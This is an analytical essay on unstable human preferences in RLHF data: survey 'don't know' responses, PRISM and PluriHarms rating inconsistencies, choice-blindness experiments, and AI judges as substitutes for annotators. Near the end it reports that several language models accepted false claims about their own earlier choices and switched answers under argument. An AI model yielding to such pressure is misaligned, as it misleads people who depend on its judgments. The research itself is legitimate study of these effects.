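Survey researchers have long disagreed about what "don't know" means. *Latent Class Analysis of Survey Questions That Include Don't Know Responses* (1989) distinguishes four reasons for the answer: having no attitude, wavering, being close to the dividing line between two answers, and misunderstanding the question. Carnaghan argues that "don't know" answers in Russian surveys came mostly from less educated and less informed people, rather than from fearful people hiding hostile opinions. Lee and Kanazawa (2000), in *Handling "Don't Know" Survey Responses*, considered the opposite possibility, that some Japanese voters had views on the parties but kept them to themselves.

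Imputation makes sense when a voter has a view but hides it. Kroh (2006) argues in *Taking "Don't Knows" as Valid Responses* that imputing an answer for someone to whom the question does not apply replaces a valid answer with a guess about what that person would say if it did.

Preference datasets rarely let annotators skip a comparison or declare a tie, so people without an opinion leave an ordinary-looking label. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, place such responses on a spectrum from no opinion to a settled preference. They draw on Converse's work from 1964, which found that many people gave nearly random answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later. Their examples come from PRISM, where the same annotator sometimes rated an identical exchange more than once on a 100-point scale:

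| Type of response | What lies behind it | Ratings by one annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, only a task to complete | 10, 50 and 100 for a polite reply to "Hello" |
| Constructed preference | A judgment made on the spot from whatever stands out | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or careless reading | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt |
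| Genuine preference | A real attitude, which may still be forming | 63 and 85 for a reply that agreed with a political statement |

The researchers found 44 cases in which the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These counts do not show how common each type is among all labels, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent ratings. They also used the content of the exchange to classify each case, so it is unsurprising that they classified every inconsistent rating of a greeting or a thank-you as a non-attitude.

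More broadly, the researchers found that the typical PRISM annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on 56% of their pairs of similar prompts. Some of these gaps are not inconsistency, since two answers to the same prompt can differ in quality. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs the researchers examined more closely, only 65 involved the same response.

The second dataset, from *PluriHarms* (2026), contains ratings by people in the United States of how harmful various prompts were. Three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words. When the same person rated both prompts in a pair, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. Most people were fairly consistent, but a sizable minority responded to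 the wording. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and readers might disagree with some of those decisions.

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistent annotators change the overall verdict. For each annotator, they compared how much ratings varied within a harm theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied within random groups of prompts that the same person had rated. They then split the annotators at the median of this measure. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. Removing the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

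That percentage is hard to interpret. A theme contains both mild and severe prompts, so an annotator who distinguishes them carefully will also give varied ratings. The verdicts also came from simulated panels of only five people. In the paper's detailed counts, 17 verdicts changed when the panels came from the more consistent half of annotators, and 11 changed when they came from the less consistent half. Some of these verdicts may therefore be close cases that any change of panel could reverse.

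The filter also creates informative missing data by removing the people who give lower harm ratings. Weighting the remaining annotators by their recorded traits would not correct this, because demographic, political and psychological variables explained almost none of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting would improve a reward model.

### One recorded share, three populations

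In their notation, a person's preference between two responses can be 1, 0 or ∅, where ∅ means no preference. The table of comparisons used so far allows only 1 and 0, and very different populations can produce the same table. Suppose 65% of people choose $A$. Half of them could have a settled view, with 80% of that half preferring $A$, while the other half choose between the responses with equal probability. Everyone could lean slightly toward $A$ and pick it 65% of the time. Or 65% could firmly prefer $A$ and 35% firmly prefer $B$.

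An AI judge that outputs $A$ with probability 65% imputes the recorded choices correctly in all three cases, and the reward gap is 0.62. But in the first population, the gap would be 1.39 if only the people who have a view were counted. Asking everyone a second time would distinguish the three populations, since 75% would repeat their choice in the first, about 55% in the second and everyone in the third. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on a stable 75% lean is defensible, but object to treating a coin toss, or a reaction to the wording, as the same kind of evidence.

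When people have no preference between two answers, an AI label adds one to the data. If the AI judge always picks the longer answer in these cases, the completed data will show a strong preference for length that people don't have.

### Choices that people do not recognize

People who don't notice when a researcher attributes the opposite choice to them may not have had a firm preference. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether 50 online workers would notice. Each worker compared 20 pairs of AI responses, and after four of the pairs, the next page presented the response they had rejected as their choice and asked them to explain it. The workers noticed 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One worker chose a response that linked the name Lucifer to Venus, then praised the rejected response, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

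The explanations show that people sometimes kept their original judgment. In 34.5% of the swaps, they did not object to the switch but gave reasons that fit the response they had first chosen. Their reasons fit the swapped response in another 21% of the swaps and were too vague to trace to either response in 35.5%.

The 91% is not an error rate for preference labels, because each person had already made a choice before the swap and ordinary labeling involves no swaps. People can also forget which of two unfamiliar texts they picked and still pick the same one again. Repeating the comparison would better test whether there is a value to impute, and Wu lists this as future work. In a more direct sign of instability, the study's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, as expected if every comparison split people about 67 to 33.

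Wu also measured how much instability a reward model can tolerate by reversing a random share of the labels in a dataset of 160,800 human comparisons. The average reward gap between preferred and rejected responses halved at 16.3% reversed labels for a model with 86 million parameters and at 32.6% for one with 2 billion. As in the earlier work on random flips, accuracy fell only slightly, by 0.9 percentage points for the smaller model with 10% of labels reversed.

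Labels from people without a preference would do less harm than these reversals, because a random label matches the original half the time. Replacing a third of the labels with random ones reverses, on average, a sixth of them. By Wu's figures, the reward signal would halve only once about 33% to 65% of labels came from people with no preference, in addition to any noise already in the dataset.

The damage also depends on which labels are unstable. Reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. People are probably also least settled on close comparisons. But this experiment reversed every label in the group, which is more like a judge with a consistent bias on close comparisons than a crowd of undecided people.

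### Four targets for one label

When a comparison has no human label, an AI label can be a guess at four different things:

- what this annotator would have said
- what a random member of a population would say
- what people would say after reflection
- which response is correct

Take two answers to a history question. $A$ is clearer but gets a date wrong, and $B$ has the right date. Of 100 people, 60 prefer $A$ and 40 prefer $B$. After checking the date, 20 of the 60 switch to $B$, and the other 40 still prefer $A$ because it explains the events better. The share for $A$ is thus 60% at first and 40% after reflection, and the correct answer is $B$. Four judges that know nothing about the individual annotator could label such comparisons as follows:

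| Judge's rule | Agreement with the annotator | Imputed share for A | Correct answers chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| A 60% of the time | 52% | 60% | 40% |
| A 40% of the time | 48% | 40% | 60% |
| Always B | 40% | 0% | 100% |

Each of the four rules is the best for exactly one target. The judge that always picks $A$ has the highest agreement rate and is wrong about the date every time. The second judge reproduces the population's first reactions, which correspond to a reward gap of 0.41 in favor of $A$. After reflection, the gap is 0.41 in favor of $B$, so a developer who switches the target from first reactions to reactions after reflection has to train the model in the opposite direction.

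The first two targets can also differ in practice. *PluriHarms* reports that predictions tailored to the individual annotator were significantly more accurate than predictions of a consensus. A developer needs data about a particular user to predict what that user would say, and a sample of the population to estimate how the population splits. The raters in that study were all in the United States and worked in English, so their split is weak evidence about people elsewhere.

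The choice of target also determines whether the correction methods described earlier help. Prediction-powered inference and debiased DPO treat the human label as the truth and move the AI labels toward it, which is right if the target is what people say at first. But if the target is the correct answer, the correction moves the estimate from a judge that always picks $B$ toward the choice of the 60% of people who missed the wrong date. For the last two targets, the human label is an error-prone measurement. Ordinary preference datasets contain no reflected judgments, so the overlap condition fails however many people labeled the comparisons.

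### When a judge might be better than a person

A defender of AI labels can reply that the goal was never to copy people's first reactions, and that an AI judge could be a better guide than an annotator to what is correct or to what people would think after reflection. This is plausible, since an annotator late in a long shift may miss a wrong date that the judge would catch. In the tests described earlier, most recent judges distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones with 94% to 98% accuracy.

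*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* presents a hypothesis that poor working conditions could bias human labels, along with a plan for testing it. If stress shifts many annotators' judgments in the same direction, a reward model learns an average over their strained and ordinary states, and collecting more labels under the same conditions does not remove the shift. Most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from content moderation, and there is less about people who rank responses.

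Low agreement between a judge and annotators does not show that the judge is better. If they agree on 70% of comparisons that have a correct answer, the judge may be right every time and the annotators 70% of the time, or the reverse. To find out, a researcher has to test both on comparisons with independently verified answers, with the annotators working under normal conditions. Randomly assigning annotators to label the same comparisons early or late in a shift would show whether tiredness causes their errors. The researcher would also need to report results separately for each topic, because a judge that is more accurate than people at checking dates may not be more accurate at judging tact.

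Wu's experiments are a reason not to assume the outcome. Wu had fifteen language models, all older than the current generation, choose between two responses and then told them they had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, but the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. When the experimenter instead argued for the other response, the median model switched to it 91% of the time. A judge that labels each comparison once, with nobody arguing, does not face this pressure, but its choice could still shift if its instructions hint at the answer a developer prefers.

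There is no record of the judgments annotators would make after reflection, so a researcher would have to collect them. A random sample of annotators could return to their comparisons on another day, rested, with more time and with sources to check. They should not see the judge's choice or its arguments first, because that might cause the very agreement later taken as evidence that the judge was right. Wu cites experiments in which people who accepted a swapped choice carried it over into later decisions. The researcher should also try more than one way of prompting reflection. If people reach different conclusions depending on which considerations they read, there is no single reflected judgment for a judge to predict.

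The judge's label would then have to predict the reflected judgments better than people's own first labels do. Whether it does can depend on whether the researcher is studying the group or individuals. In the history example, a judge that always picks $B$ picks the answer that most people prefer after checking the date, while the majority of first labels favors the wrong one. But 80 of the 100 people keep their first choice, so a person's first label predicts their considered view 80% of the time, compared with 60% for the judge's label.
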